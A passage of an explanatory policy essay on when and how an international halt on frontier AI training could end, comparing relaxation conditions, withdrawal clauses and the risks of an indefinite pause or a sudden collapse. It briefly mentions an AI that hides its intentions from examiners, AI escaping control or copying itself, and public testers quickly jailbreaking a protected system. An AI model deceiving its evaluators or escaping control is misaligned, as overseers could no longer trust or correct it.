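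The Council would also have trouble judging the first condition. Researchers would build their track record on the models that a halt allows, but Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems. After ten years of success with weak models, researchers might therefore still know little about aligning a superintelligence. Some critics of the draft would rather continue development slowly under strict control, partly so that researchers can study stronger models. The draft could allow some of this, because its technical body can exempt training runs above the limit, but each exemption would bring the world closer to what the halt is meant to prevent.

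Expert agreement is no easier to measure. Scher and colleagues don't say which experts count or how many of them must agree. Researchers with shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to call a method safe, and researchers whose funding depended on the halt might have a reason to ask for more time. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes lifting its ban depend on scientific consensus and public support, also doesn't specify who would decide whether those conditions had been met.

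### What earlier treaties offer

Older treaties give little guidance on when and how to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

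The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, was to last 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. Either country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests in danger. The two countries did not have to decide when nuclear missiles would become safe, because nobody expected them to. Most supporters of a halt hope that advanced AI will become safe one day, so they need a clause that these treaties did not have, setting out how to decide when it has.

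Finke finds a partial model in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which protects the ozone layer. Its members weren't sure enough of the science to accept specific limits on harmful chemicals, so they promised to do research first. Two years later, they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would have countries limit AI at once and work out afterward when to relax the limits.

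### Grading the options

Finke calls anything that loosens the limits a relaxation condition, and proposes four tests for a good one. It should be accurate, reflecting the real danger even when companies try to satisfy its wording without making AI safer, or when someone else tries to keep it from being satisfied. It should be verifiable, so that all parties can tell when it has been met. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving governments a plausible way out if they change their minds. It also helps if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

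Finke ranks accuracy first in importance, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. The grades below are Finke's own judgments.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
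| No accidents or misuse involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| An expiry date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only option rated High for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government might weigh unemployment differently from the council, or be willing to accept more risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, such as mathematically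 proving that an AI system meets safety requirements. Many AI developers consider such proofs unachievable.

A practical test can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If governments had made the first test their condition for loosening the limits, they would have loosened them for a system that outsiders could quickly break.

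Counting accidents and misuse is simpler. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But a year with few incidents under a halt would be weak evidence that more capable AI is safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Similarly, if the halt can't end until a particular country joins a global AI project, that country can prolong the halt by staying out.

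Finke recommends letting a new organization work out the conditions while the limits are in force. The agreement would last five years, and in that time the organization would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end.

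This is sensible, because nobody knows the right conditions yet and a five-year deadline would push governments to look for them. But it gives a lot of power to whoever wants to resume first. In the example above, India could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension, unless the parties had arranged for some of them to decide on behalf of all, which Finke suggests as a variation. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, delay keeps the halt in place, so the Council member most reluctant to resume has the power.

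The limits Finke assumes cap the computation used in training but don't ban research, and Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under them. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years (3⁵ = 243). A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. While the organization was still discussing its conditions, developers might build the kind of model it was worried about.

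Finke mentions that governments could avoid the problem altogether by banning specific abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or to do a large part of today's intellectual work. Such a ban would never need relaxing if it described the danger correctly. But nobody has tests for these abilities that a determined developer couldn't fool.

### Leaving early

A single country can also withdraw from a halt. Finke uses the traditional withdrawal clause about extraordinary events, and so do Scher and colleagues, but their aims are opposite.

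Finke wants members to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them. In Finke's scenario, a country that never signed gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. That is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

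Scher and colleagues would rely on sanctions and, if necessary, force to deal with such an outsider, so they see less reason to let members leave quickly. Their draft requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even then, the country could face Protective Actions if credible evidence showed it was working toward superintelligence.

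A government that wanted to restart AI development would gain almost nothing by following this procedure, because it would lose its chips and remain a target. It might do better to stay in and cheat, or to break the agreement openly and keep the chips. The procedure mainly suits a government that has no interest in advanced AI but dislikes the inspections. To prevent a worse kind of exit, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

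Finke's rule is easier for countries to accept, but it makes a halt fragile. A country that left with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, about three weeks after its four-month notice ran out. Other members would have spent those months preparing to do the same.

Which of the two rules a government prefers depends again on the danger it fears most. A government that fears misalignment most will want leaving to be difficult for everyone. Japan, in the example, might insist on a quick exit in case China cheated. A country that worried about how the United States and China would use their power on the Council might do the same.

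### How a temporary halt could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett behind MIRI's proposals) argued in 2023 that a pause on AI might never end. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* refers readers to his argument.

He acknowledges that his historical evidence is mixed. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but bans on human cloning have lasted. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that turned into a phase-out.

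Barnett gives several reasons why AI might follow the German example. A dangerous AI could hide its intentions from its examiners, so developers might be unable to prove that any new system was safe, perhaps for decades or centuries. People who wanted to protect their jobs, or disliked change, could take over the campaign for a pause and keep it going. The longer a halt lasted, the more suddenly AI might advance afterward, as developers used the chips that had accumulated. Governments that feared this jump would extend the halt, which would make the jump larger.

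Barnett expects the benefits of extra time for safety research to shrink as a halt goes on, while the harm grows. As chips and training methods improve, enforcement has to reach more people, and he thinks a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. The habits formed under such a state might outlast it, and he points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. Scher and colleagues would slow these improvements by banning the research behind them, but Barnett sees policing that research as part of the danger.

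He doesn't think a truly permanent halt is very likely. Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI, goes further in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* and thinks humanity is very likely to build AI of roughly human ability eventually, unless some other catastrophe sets civilization back. That is reassuring about the distant future, but a halt could still last 50 years longer than necessary.

### Whether governments would lift it

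Supporters reply that governments can lift an unnecessary halt, but extinction is permanent. Scher and colleagues make a version of this argument. They don't know how hard alignment is, so they would prepare for a long halt, which world leaders could later decide to shorten.

This difference is a good reason to accept some unnecessary delay. But a halt ends only if the people with power over it decide to end it, and some of them would benefit from keeping it. If it ended, inspectors would lose their jobs, and the United States and China would lose their control over other countries' chips. Companies that already owned the strongest models would face new competitors, which the halt had barred from training better ones.

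Requiring agreement makes the delay longer even if nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose AI has become safe enough, and the American and Chinese governments each have a 30 percent chance of recognizing this and wanting to resume in any given year. If those chances are independent, both governments agree in only 9 percent of years (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and the average wait is about 11 years. At the present rate, about 680 million people would die in that time. If a safe superintelligence could have prevented nearly all of those deaths, the delay would lead to almost as many deaths as would be expected from a 10 percent chance of killing everyone now alive.

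The argument from reversibility could also keep a halt going indefinitely. At every review, somebody can say that governments could reverse a decision to wait another three years but not a mistaken decision to resume. To end a halt, governments have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

About 0.8 percent of people now alive die each year. By Bostrom's method of weighing a delay, considering only these people, if the remaining risk of extinction were 1 percent, another year would be worthwhile only if it removed about 0.8 percentage points of that risk. Someone who also counts future generations would keep waiting for much smaller reductions. Two governments could therefore accept the same evidence about alignment and still want to resume development decades apart.

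Better rules could make an unnecessary extension less likely. The draft could require the Council to publish, at each three-yearly review, which conditions remain unmet and what evidence would satisfy them. It could also have experts from outside the inspectorate judge whether the conditions had been met, and guarantee the inspectors' pensions whether or not the halt continued. A reluctant superpower could still refuse to agree, but it would have to explain its refusal in public.

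### A sudden end

The opposite danger is that a halt collapses before anyone is ready. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, after preparing while the moratorium was still in force, and two months later it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Barnett counts this among the moratoriums that became permanent, because a treaty banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, but the moratorium had already collapsed by then.

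An AI halt could end in the same way, with a war, the discovery of a secret project or the withdrawal of a superpower. How far AI then jumped ahead would depend on what had accumulated. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a given budget would buy 16 times as much after ten years. If training methods also kept improving threefold each year, they would make each unit of computation about 59,000 times as effective. The two together give almost a millionfold increase:

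16 × 59,000 ≈ 940,000

If a research ban slowed improvement in methods to a tenth of its usual pace, the second factor would be only three, and the total would be 48. So a research ban would make the halt last longer and also make a collapse less dangerous. It wouldn't remove the danger, because the MIRI draft lets factories keep making AI chips. After ten years there could be many more chips, all available for training as soon as the limits stopped working.

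A known end date could make the jump after a halt worse. Finke warns that developers who expected a halt to end on a fixed date would spend the months before it preparing for a rapid expansion. Governments might then have to restrict those preparations too, and such restrictions would be harder to enforce. But a halt with no end date is more likely to continue indefinitely, as Barnett fears.

Finke's plan to raise the computing limit gradually is a better way to end a halt. Governments could, for example, raise the limit tenfold at a time, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in three steps. Inspectors could study the new models after each step, and governments could stop again if the results were alarming. The plan relies on each step being small enough that the new models could still be controlled, and pessimists doubt that anyone could know this in advance.

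Gradual steps also don't help if the halt collapses, because nobody would be enforcing the next limit. To prepare for a collapse, governments could restrict the production of new chips during the halt, though this would make AI services more expensive. Britain, in the example, would probably accept this. Japan might prefer to keep a large stock of chips in case China broke the agreement first, but that stock would make a collapse more dangerous for everyone.
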